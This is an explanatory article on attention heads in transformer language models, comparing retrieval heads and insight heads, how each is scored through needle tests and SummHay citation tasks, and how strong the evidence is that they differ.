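# Insight heads, summarisation heads and retrieval heads in language models

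## What are attention heads and retrieval heads?

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network on which almost all current language models run. It takes information from earlier parts of a text and adds it to the model's running representation of the current part. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, try to find out what particular heads do. In 2024 one group reported that a small share of heads, which it named retrieval heads, does most of the copying when a model answers a question from a long document. Other researchers have since proposed "summarisation heads" and "insight heads", which are supposed to help with answers that draw on scattered passages. It is still an open question how far these names refer to different heads, and how far different tests for each kind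 identify the same heads.

### How a head reads and writes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, often called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but later layers can read what earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get the logits, a raw score for every token in its vocabulary.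 The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

It makes sense to talk about a single attention head because the model adds the heads' outputs together. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum with a term for each head and each MLP, so one can compute a head's direct effect on the logit of each possible next token. Its indirect effect, through later layers that use its output, is harder to measure and usually requires an experiment.

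Take a model that has read a long document and is about to produce the next word of an answer. At the current token, in position $i$, the head multiplies the token's vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ of every token up to and including the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The head divides that number by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors (often 64 or 128), and softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. With three tokens and match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each token's vector into a value. The head averages the values according to the weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the size of the residual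 stream, where the head adds it in. In one line:

$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The four matrices form two separate pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention weights and form what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head then writes. To show that the split is real, Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice, recording every attention weight in the first run and holding the weights at those values in the second. Any remaining variation in the heads' output then comes from the OV circuits.

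Two heads can read from the same word and do different things with it. One might copy the word by raising its logit, while another might pass on only that the word is plural. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a tiny one-layer model were copying heads by their measure. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense. They say they could not settle on one right definition of copying.

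The two circuits also differ in how easy they are to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, whereas the values are dense vectors whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. This is probably why so many of the scores for classifying heads, including the retrieval score, use only attention weights.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model generates more text, so the model computes them once and stores them in memory, in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta with seven billion parameters, it takes up less than one gigabyte for 2,000 tokens and more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000. If only a few heads need the distant parts of a text, engineers could save memory by discarding most of the cache for the other heads.

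### Testing what a head contributes

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads, but not whether the model needs the information from them. To test that, researchers interfere with the head and observe how the model's output changes. The simplest method is zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros. Masking a head is usually the same thing, since it multiplies the head's output by zero. Researchers can also mask particular tokens, so that the head cannot read them but otherwise works normally.

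Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may never have received it as a head's output. Some of the damage after zero ablation can therefore come from this unusual input rather than from the missing information. Mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many texts, is less disruptive. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, it removes information that varies between texts and keeps what stays constant, such as generic grammar processing.

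Activation patching is even more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component, such as a single head, with the saved activity. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The swap doesn't change anything the two prompts share, including the language and the fact that the answer is a city. Patching activity from a corrupted run into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching from the good run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

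All these methods can understate a head's importance, because when a researcher disables a head, other heads that had been doing little may partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the head was doing nothing.

A large drop in a score can also be ambiguous. Suppose that disabling a set of heads A lowers the score on a copying test from 90% to 40% but does not change the quality of summaries. The heads in A may serve copying, or the copying test may be more fragile because it demands exact words, so that almost any damage of that size would lower the score. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with patients who had brain injuries, and responded by looking for a double dissociation. For heads, this means that disabling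 set A harms task 1 but not task 2, while disabling set B harms task 2 but not task 1. Fragility cannot explain both results, since each task would have to be more fragile than the other.

A single ablation with a random control is not enough to show that a set of components in a language model has a special connection with a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five small open models on six tasks, from addition to school science questions, and found the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each task. For most tasks, disabling that set did more harm than disabling a random set of the same size and composition, the control that most papers in this area report. But disabling a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the other tasks' sets under one method of selecting components, and by 5.4 points more under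 a second method. The result does not carry over directly to sets made up of attention heads alone, because large MLP blocks made up much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared.

### Locating, copying, understanding, combining

Papers on retrieval and its alternatives use words like "retrieve", "use" and "synthesise" loosely, and they tend not to distinguish between four important operations. Suppose a long travel guide contains the sentence "The ferry to Skarvik leaves at 7:40 from pier 3."

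To answer any question about the ferry using the guide, the model has to find that sentence among thousands of others. If asked when and from where the ferry leaves, it can then copy "7:40 from pier 3". If asked whether a traveller who wakes at nine can catch it, the model has to infer "no" from the sentence's meaning, because the word itself isn't there. And if another chapter states that the first train reaches the harbour at 7:55, the model has to combine the two passages to warn the traveller not to rely on the train.

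Copying, inference and combination all require the model to locate passages. A head that only locates passages will therefore be active during all three, and ablating it will harm all three. To show that a head serves combination in particular, an experiment has to hold the locating constant.

### The needle test and the retrieval score

Researchers identify retrieval heads by testing for copying. In 2023 Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) at a random place in a long text on other subjects (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the test to look inside models while they answered. The needle in their running example is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, which is to have a sandwich in Dolores Park when the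 sun is out. They checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from what the models had learned in training. A revised version of the paper appeared under the same title at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Wu and colleagues count a head as copying a token when two conditions hold at the moment the model produces it. The token must belong to the needle. And the single position that gets the head's highest attention weight must lie in the needle and hold that same token. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of those that head $h$ copies in this sense, then

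$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle's answer is "blue door behind the bakery", that each word is one token, and that the model gives the answer correctly.

| Token the model produces | Where the head's strongest attention falls | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
| door | "door" in the needle | yes |
| behind | the first token of the whole text | no |
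| the | a "the" elsewhere in the haystack | no |
| bakery | "bakery" in the needle | yes |

The head copies three tokens out of five and scores 0.6. Attention to the first token, as in the third row, is common. Researchers call that token an attention sink, and the weight on it seems to contribute little. A head's final score is its average over about 600 tests for each model. Wu and colleagues used three sets of needle, question and haystack, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions in each. A head with an average above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head. If the head in the table scored 0.6 in a quarter of the tests and zero in the rest, its average would be 0.15 and it would qualify.

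Wu and colleagues describe the cut-off as copying in at least 10% of the test cases. By their formula, though, it is an average share of tokens, so a head that copied one token in eight in every test would also qualify. They also report the activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token, which can differ greatly from the average share. A version of Llama 2 7B with extra training on long texts had 12 heads with an activation frequency of 1, and Yi-6B-200K had 36. Many weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich", and were inactive for the rest of the needle.

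### What Wu and colleagues found

They tested models from four open families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5) with 6 to 34 billion parameters, plus a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B. They report that fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, though their detailed figures range from about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Another 25% to 52%, a group that is rarely mentioned, copied something but too seldom to pass the cut-off of 0.1. The share of heads that count as retrieval heads therefore depends a good deal on the cut-off, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), building on the same detection method, treats as an adjustable setting.

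Retrieval heads were present before any training on long texts. The retrieval scores of corresponding heads correlated at 0.84 between the original Llama 2 7B, which handles about 4,000 tokens, and a version trained further to handle 80,000. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen 1.5 and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral and Mixtral. It was near zero between models from different families, but little can be concluded from this, because heads with the same layer and number in different families don't correspond to each other.

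Masking retrieval heads gave causal evidence of their role. In the long-text version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy on needle tests was 63.6% after masking the top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model in the comparison fell below 50%. When only the strongest heads were masked, models tended to return part of the needle, such as the park without the sandwich. When more were masked, they made up a fluent alternative, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the start of the text.

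For tasks beyond the needle test, they used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, and scored the model's answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered the score to 47.5, and masking 100 lowered it to 32.3, while masking the same numbers of random heads left it between 55 and 57. This is good evidence that retrieval heads matter for extracting an answer from a text, on a task closer to ordinary use than the needle test.

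The results on chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, need more care.

| GSM8K, school mathematics, with chain of thought | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No masking | 45.1 |
| 50 retrieval heads masked | 22.1 |
| 100 retrieval heads masked | 2.0 |
| 50 random heads masked | 34.4 |
| 100 random heads masked | 21.3 |

Retrieval heads clearly matter more than random ones. In the failures that Wu and colleagues show, the model misses a number given in the question and makes up another. But masking 100 random heads already halves the score, so a fair part of the loss comes from disrupting a long computation, whichever heads are masked. Wu and colleagues also report that masking hardly matters when the model must answer without written steps. GSM8K is weak evidence for this, because the unmasked model got under 3% right and the score had almost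 no room to fall. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, supports the claim better, since every condition without written steps scored between 54% and 57%.

MuSiQue is the dataset most relevant to synthesis because its questions need facts from several passages. With chain of thought, F1 scores on it were between 9 and 15 points in every condition, whether or not heads were masked. These scores are too low and too close together to show whether retrieval heads help the model combine facts.

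### What later work confirmed and revised

These results date from 2024 and come from models that are now several generations old. Later work has continued to find such heads and build on them. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving how models use long texts, still describes retrieval heads as sparse, at less than 5% of all heads. However, it selects its own heads with a different method, from *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025). That method drops the copying condition and uses examples from realistic tasks to rank heads by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passages.

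There is less support for the idea that retrieval heads form a short, fixed list. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Wu and colleagues' two conditions separately at each step of the answer, in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the conditions at any one step, but the heads kept changing, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads (23%) met them at some point. That share is close to the 25% to 52% of heads that Wu and colleagues had found copying occasionally.

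Lin and colleagues then masked whichever heads were copying at each step. Retrieval collapsed at almost every text length and needle position, whereas masking the same number of heads from the top of the fixed ranking impaired it only at some lengths and positions. Part of that gap arises because their procedure used the answer to select the heads. They ran the model once to see which heads attended to the token it was about to produce, disabled those heads, and ran the step again. Even so, a fixed list evidently omits heads that particular tokens depend on, so masking "the retrieval heads" from such a list leaves some retrieval intact.

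Newer evidence also casts some doubt on Wu and colleagues' remark that about 5% of heads are retrieval heads whatever the model. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of equal size with different numbers and widths of heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total. These models also retrieved better. The same study links the benefit of long-text training to changes in token embeddings and MLPs more than to changes in attention patterns alone, which fits the earlier finding that retrieval heads exist before that training.

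### What the retrieval score leaves out

A head scores only when the model produces a word that appears in the needle and the head's strongest attention is on that word. In the ferry example, if the model paraphrases "7:40" as "twenty to eight", no head can score on those words, not even the head that found the sentence. The same is true when the model answers "no" to the traveller who wakes at nine. Another reason the standard test can't detect combination is that it hides only one needle. Even with two needles, a head that divided its attention between them would score for at most one, because only the highest weight counts.

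The retrieval score also doesn't measure what a head writes. It uses the attention weights and the model's final output, but not the OV circuit that connects them. A head may attend to the right word while a different head puts that word into the answer. The later insight score drops the requirement that the attended word match the output word, and measures only whether a head's strongest attention falls on a supporting passage. Other later scores measure what a head writes towards the answer.

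A low retrieval score can therefore mean either that the head does nothing with the passage or that it does something other than copy. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* makes a similar criticism, that the score may miss heads involved in paraphrasing or reasoning over the text.

Wu and colleagues partly answered this. In their 2024 abstract they mention only retrieving information, and in the 2025 abstract they add "either copy-paste or paraphrase". They did not change the method for finding the heads, but added a few examples in which the model paraphrases or answers questions about invented places. Given a sentence on the Whispering Forest of Lunthera, the model produced a sound paraphrase with 100 random heads masked. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it wrote of the "Lunthara Woods" and lost most of the content. Heads found by a copying test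 therefore clearly matter when a model rewords a sentence. But the paraphrase still has to reproduce the name "Lunthera", which was among the things the model got wrong, so the example cannot distinguish a head that handles meaning from one that copies unfamiliar words into a sentence that other parts of the model are composing.

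## How are insight heads defined and scored?

The retrieval score gives a head no credit for finding the right passage if the model then answers in other words. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) faced an extreme case, in which models had to name the documents that support a statement. The correct answer was a pair of document numbers, which shared almost no words with the passages that justified it. They devised the insight score to find heads that attend to those passages, and a head with a positive score is an insight head.

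Insight heads take their name from a summarisation test in which an "insight" is a specific fact that the test's designers planted in several documents.

### Summary of a Haystack

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues introduced the SummHay test in *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) because several leading models already had near-perfect scores on needle tests. They wanted a harder long-text task that a program could still grade.

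Laban and colleagues start from a topic, such as three students discussing how to prepare for an exam. A language model proposes subtopics, such as managing stress, and writes several insights for each. An insight must be specific, normally with a number, a date or a name in it, and must belong to only one subtopic. For example, in one insight a student suggests a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study and mentions the Pomodoro technique. The language model then writes the documents one at a time, working a random selection of insights into each text of about 750 words. The resulting set of documents, called a haystack, has about 100 documents, 93,000 tokens and 62 insights, and every insight appears in at least five documents. Since Laban and colleagues know which insights went into which documents, they have an answer key before any system writes a summary.

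The benchmark has 92 tasks and ten haystacks, five made up of conversations and five of news articles. Each task asks about one subtopic, for example what the students say about managing stress. The system has to answer with a bullet-point summary and follow each point with the numbers of the documents that contain it. The prompt fixes the number of bullet points at the number of planted insights, which keeps the summaries at similar lengths.

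Three scores, each from 0 to 100, measure the result. For coverage, a grader checks each planted insight against the summary and gives 100 points if a bullet point states it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The coverage score is the average. The citation score considers only the insights that the summary covers. For each one it compares the cited documents with the answer key and computes F1, which here combines precision (the share of cited documents that are correct) with recall (the share of correct documents that the summary cites). The Joint Score multiplies coverage by citation F1 for each insight and averages the products, with zero for every missing insight. Laban and colleagues give an example with three insights:

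| Planted insight | Documents that contain it | Documents cited | Coverage | Citation F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute break after every 25 minutes | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 29 | 29 |
| The Calm app for 15 minutes each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 73 | 36.5 |
| Ten minutes of deep breathing at night | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | no matching bullet point | 0 | none | 0 |

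The summary mentions the Calm app but leaves out the 15 minutes each morning, so it gets half the coverage points for that insight. Its coverage score is 50, its citation score 51 and its Joint Score about 22. GPT-4o did the grading for most of the study. Its coverage judgements correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' judgements, which correlated at 0.77 with one another.

### How well models do on SummHay

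In 2024 most models could report what the documents contained but were poor at citing them. Given a whole haystack, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 for coverage but 22.3 for citation, and its Joint Score was 18.0. GPT-4o's Joint Score was 11.4, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 37.8. Two human annotators averaged 56.1 over ten summaries, but they read only the relevant documents, about 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o's score rose to 43.4 when it too was given only documents selected with the answer key, so much of its difficulty with the full haystack was in picking out the right documents.

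Later figures come from a shortened version with about 20 documents. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports Joint Scores of 31.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.7 for OpenAI's o3, 29.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.9 for GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Zhao and colleagues used, scored 7.6.

The performance of the strongest current models is harder to judge because newer studies use the tasks for other purposes. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the 92 summary tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three other models to measure how much performance falls when a user spreads an instruction over several messages. Of six kinds of task, performance fell least on summaries. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a similar test of newer models but gives no separate figure for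 summaries. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) keeps the full-length haystacks but measures how much a summary's content overlaps with a reference summary, so its results are not comparable with Joint Scores.

### What Zhao and colleagues kept

Zhao and colleagues kept the planted insights and the citations but dropped the summary. Their model reads ten documents and then one statement, and has to output the numbers of the two documents that support the statement. They prompt it to output only the numbers in brackets, such as "[3][7]".

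In one example, the statement is that global central banks coordinated to provide more US dollars and prevent a liquidity crunch in the international financial system. Document 24 has a passage on the increased supply of dollars and on coordination among major financial institutions. Document 27 has a longer passage on the same events, which also mentions daily currency swaps by the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the eurozone. The correct answer is "[24][27]".

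To answer correctly, the model has to find two passages that match the statement despite different wording, then copy two numbers from the documents' labels rather than from the passages. It does not have to combine information, because documents 24 and 27 each support the statement independently. A model that checked the ten documents one by one and listed those that passed would get full marks. The original SummHay task is closer to synthesis, since a good summary gathers different insights from different documents and merges repeated ones.

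Zhao and colleagues wanted to know why training on artificial data only sometimes teaches a model to handle long texts; they were not studying synthesis. They built artificial versions of each task and checked whether training on them engaged the same heads as training on the real task. In some versions of the citation task, GPT-4o-mini rephrased or simplified the insights. In the most abstract version, each "document" is a list of 180 random four-character strings, and the model has to name the two lists that contain a given string, such as "NGOW". The strings match exactly, so a model can solve this version without understanding any sentence.

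### The models and their training

The two models were Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Both are small and, by late 2026, old. Zhao and colleagues extended the length of text the models could handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by raising one constant in RoPE, the method these models use to represent word order. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A larger constant slows the rotation, which keeps the angles between distant tokens closer to those in the model's original training. The Mistral model's heads can attend only to a limited window of previous tokens, which Zhao and colleagues widened to 16,000.

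Zhao and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of each model for each task. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8, so it has far fewer numbers to learn than the full matrix. They applied LoRA only to the attention modules, reasoning from earlier research that attention heads handle information in the text, while MLPs mostly store knowledge from training. They also repeated the experiments on Llama 3 with LoRA on all modules.

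An insight score therefore describes a model that has just been trained to cite documents. In the main experiments, this training could change only the model's attention. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, looked for retrieval heads in models that had not been trained on the needle test. A head that attends to supporting passages after the citation training may not do so in the model that Meta or Mistral released.

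The citation task had only 400 examples, 360 for training and 40 for validation. Zhao and colleagues computed the scores on the validation examples, so each head's insight score should be an average over 40 cases. If those cases come from the original SummHay haystacks, they cover at most ten topics.

The citation texts may also have been much shorter than 32,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe how they lengthened the texts for the other two tasks to that size, but do not mention doing so for this one. Ten SummHay documents of average length total about 9,300 tokens, only a little more than the models could originally handle.

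### Two tasks for comparison

In multi-document question answering (MDQA), each question can be answered from just one of many paragraphs. The paper's example asks "what is don quixote's horse's name". One paragraph about the horse contains the name Rocinante, while another describes a sculpture of Don Quixote on horseback and does not answer the question. Zhao and colleagues extended the texts from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens by adding paragraphs that looked relevant but were not. They used 1,400 examples, with 140 held out.

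Answering a question in MuSiQue, which Wu and colleagues also used, requires several linked passages. Zhao and colleagues chose questions with three steps, where each step needs the answer to the one before. In their artificial version, for example, the model must find "the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ". The entry for KVTJ lists its ERQG as FQDR, the entry for FQDR lists its UDPB as BPUG, and the entry for BPUG lists its TZAM as XDPW, which is the answer. In the real version, the links are facts about people, places and works, each in a different document. To reach 32,000 tokens, Zhao and colleagues added filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They used 400 examples and held out 40.

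MuSiQue remained difficult for later, much larger models. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 40% of MuSiQue's four-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 49%.

MuSiQue is the only one of the three tasks that requires a model to combine passages. The citation task, which insight heads are named for, has two supporting passages, but they are not linked.

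### The two formulas

For MDQA and MuSiQue, Zhao and colleagues use a version of the retrieval score. Let $y^*$ be the tokens of the correct answer. Let $G_h$ be the set of tokens that head $h$ copies from the place where the answer appears in the text, judged by its strongest attention as before. The head's score on one example is

$$S_h=\frac{|G_h\cap y^*|}{|y^*|}$$

and its final score is the average over all examples. This differs from the score of Wu and colleagues in two ways. It counts tokens of the answer alone, where they counted tokens of the whole needle. And any head with an average above zero counts as a retrieval head, whereas they required 0.1. Suppose "Rocinante" consists of three tokens and a head copies one of them, then copies nothing in the other 139 examples. Its average is about 0.002, and it still counts.

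On MuSiQue, only the last of the three passages needs to contain the final answer. The formula therefore gives a head no credit for attending to the first two, even though this helps the model find the third.

Zhao and colleagues also report scores from the same formula for the citation task, where $y^*$ consists of document numbers. But the heads it finds attend to the number in a document's label, which reveals little about how the model selected the documents to cite. Zhao and colleagues considered it more useful to look for heads that attend to the evidence, so they replaced the answer $y^*$ with $f^*$, the text of the two supporting passages.

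A fraction would no longer work well, because the passages are much longer than the answer. If the model produces five tokens and the passages have 160, a head that read a new word of the evidence at every step would score only 5/160, or about 0.03. So the insight score for a single example is either one or zero:

$$S_h=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|G_h\cap f^*|>0\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals one if the condition in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. A head scores one on an example if it has at least one hit, so its average score is the share of examples in which it had a hit.

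### A worked example

The answer to the question about central banks is "[24][27]". To keep the example short, we ignore the brackets and treat each document number as one token. The table shows where each of three imaginary heads attends most strongly.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the model produces "24" | "24" in the label of document 24 | "dollars" in the passage in document 24 | "dollars" in the passage in document 24 |
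| While the model produces "27" | "27" in the label of document 27 | "liquidity" in the passage in document 27 | "27" in the label of document 27 |
| Retrieval score | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insight score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At these two moments, Head A copies the numbers and never attends to the evidence. Head B does the opposite. Head C does each once and scores on both measures, so the definitions allow one head to be both a retrieval head and an insight head.

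Across ten such examples, if head A copies both numbers in six, one number in two and neither in the other two, its retrieval score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7. If, in three of the ten, head B's strongest attention falls on a supporting passage at least once, its insight score is 0.3. The retrieval score is an average share of answer tokens and the insight score is a share of examples, so these values don't show that head A is more than twice as specialised as head B.

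Any positive average qualifies, so one hit in 40 examples is enough to make a head an insight head. Random attention would very likely produce that. Suppose the two passages make up 160 of 9,000 tokens, and the model produces five tokens, counting brackets. A head whose strongest attention fell on a random token each time would hit a supporting passage in about 9% of examples, and would have a 97% chance of at least one hit in 40. Real heads don't attend at random, and many put most of their weight on the first token of the text. Still, a very low positive score is very weak evidence that a head selectively attends to the supporting passages.

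### An ambiguity in the definition

The table gives head B an insight score of 1, but the formula, read literally, would give it zero. Zhao and colleagues define $G_h$ as a set of tokens that the model produces and the head retrieves by attending to the same token in the text. In the citation task the model produces document numbers and brackets, which rarely appear in the supporting passages. The quoted passages about central banks contain neither "24" nor "27", so under this definition no head could score on them. In other passages a head could score only by coincidence, for example if the model cites document 25 and the head attends to the "25" in a passage about 25-minute study sessions.

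Zhao and colleagues almost certainly did not mean this. They report dozens of insight heads, and in a footnote they describe these heads as attending to the insight text within the document. The natural interpretation is that, for the insight score, $G_h$ contains the tokens that receive the head's strongest attention, whether or not the model produces the same token. The table uses this interpretation, which is the only one under which the score works as they intended.

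Scoring each of 40 examples as one or zero does not explain all of Zhao and colleagues' numbers. Under that method, any head that scores above zero must average at least 1/40, or 0.025, and so must any group of such heads. Yet Zhao and colleagues report lower averages for groups of heads that scored above zero after training on the real task but not after training on an artificial version. For Llama 3 on the citation task, these group averages lie between 0.008 and 0.021. They may have used more than 40 examples or computed some kind of fraction. They do not link to the code for their scores, so the reason is unclear.

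Zhao and colleagues also do not explain how they identified the supporting passages in the real documents. The answer key that Laban and colleagues describe links each insight to documents, not to particular sentences. Marking longer passages would make hits easier. If a passage included the document's label, a head that merely copied the number would also earn an insight score.

These uncertainties affect the number of insight heads and the size of their scores more than the basic idea, which is to find heads that attend to the evidence while the model writes something else. But even a perfectly clear version of the score would record attention only while the model produces its answer. The documents come before the statement in the prompt, so the model can start comparing the two while it processes the statement, before it produces any of the answer. A head that contributed only to this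 early comparison would have an insight score of zero. The method for finding query-focused retrieval heads would be more likely to detect it, because that method measures attention from the question.

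## How strong is the evidence that insight heads differ from retrieval heads?

Zhao and colleagues found that, in the citation task, the heads that attend to supporting passages are almost entirely different from the heads that copy the document numbers. This is probably right as a description of where the heads attend. It is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of heads serve different abilities, because finding a passage and giving its number could be two steps of one lookup.

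### Comparing the scores

To compare two tasks, they put the scores of all 1,024 heads into a list for each task and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_h u_h v_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h u_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h v_h^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the same heads score in the same proportions, and 0 if no head has a positive score in both lists. Doubling every score in one list changes nothing. Here is a made-up model with only four heads:

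| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers in task X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Copying answers in task Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attending to evidence | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

For tasks X and Y, the products of the scores add up to 0.606. The square roots in the denominator are about 1.00 and 0.70, so the similarity is about 0.86. For task X and the evidence scores, the products add up to 0.084 and both square roots are about 1.00, so the similarity is about 0.08. But all four heads have positive scores in both of these rows, so if any positive score counts, all four would be both retrieval heads and insight heads. A low cosine means that the strongest heads differ, but the two sets can still share many members. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many heads belong to both.

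Their results for the real tasks are below. "Document numbers" means retrieval scores on the citation task, and "evidence" means insight scores on the same task.

| Scores compared | Llama 3 | Mistral | Llama 3, all modules tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA answers and MuSiQue answers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| MDQA answers and document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| MuSiQue answers and document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
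| MDQA answers and evidence | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MuSiQue answers and evidence | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Document numbers and evidence | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Much the same heads copy the answer in both question-answering tasks, although MDQA needs one passage and MuSiQue needs three. Combining passages may still require special heads, because the MuSiQue score measures only copying of the final answer and could miss a head that helps to connect the facts.

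Heads that copy document numbers are fairly similar to heads that copy answers. The insight scores are less similar to these, and least similar to the document-number scores from the same task. The similarities hardly change when training can alter the whole model rather than only the attention modules. For comparison, the scores on a real task and on its artificial versions have similarities above 0.66, except for the versions made of random strings.

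A similarity of 0.08 is about what two unrelated sets of heads would produce. Suppose that 48 heads have insight scores and 150 have document-number scores, all equally strong, and that both sets are scattered at random among the 1,024. They would share about seven heads, and the cosine would be $7/\sqrt{48\times150}$, or 0.08. (The 150 is an assumption based on the question-answering tasks, because the paper gives no count for document numbers.)

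### How many there are, and in which layers

After training on the real citation task, 48 of Llama 3's 1,024 heads and 91 of Mistral's had a positive insight score. More heads had positive retrieval scores: 157 on MDQA and 129 on MuSiQue in Llama 3, and 178 on MDQA and 111 on MuSiQue in Mistral.

In both models the insight heads are concentrated in the middle layers. The retrieval heads lie mostly in the last two-thirds of the network, which Zhao and colleagues connect with the final step of copying the answer to the output. These ranges overlap, since the last two-thirds of a 32-layer model start at around layer 11. The two kinds of head only tend to lie in different layers, and Zhao and colleagues show this tendency in heatmaps without a statistic.

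A head needs only one hit in the 40 examples to count as an insight head, so some could qualify by accident. By the earlier estimate, a head that attended at random would have a 97% chance of at least one hit, and if all heads behaved like that, about 995 would qualify. Only 48 did, so nearly all heads in Llama 3 hardly attend to the supporting passages at all. This is probably because a head without a match tends to attend to the first token of the text, as Wu and colleagues saw in retrieval heads.

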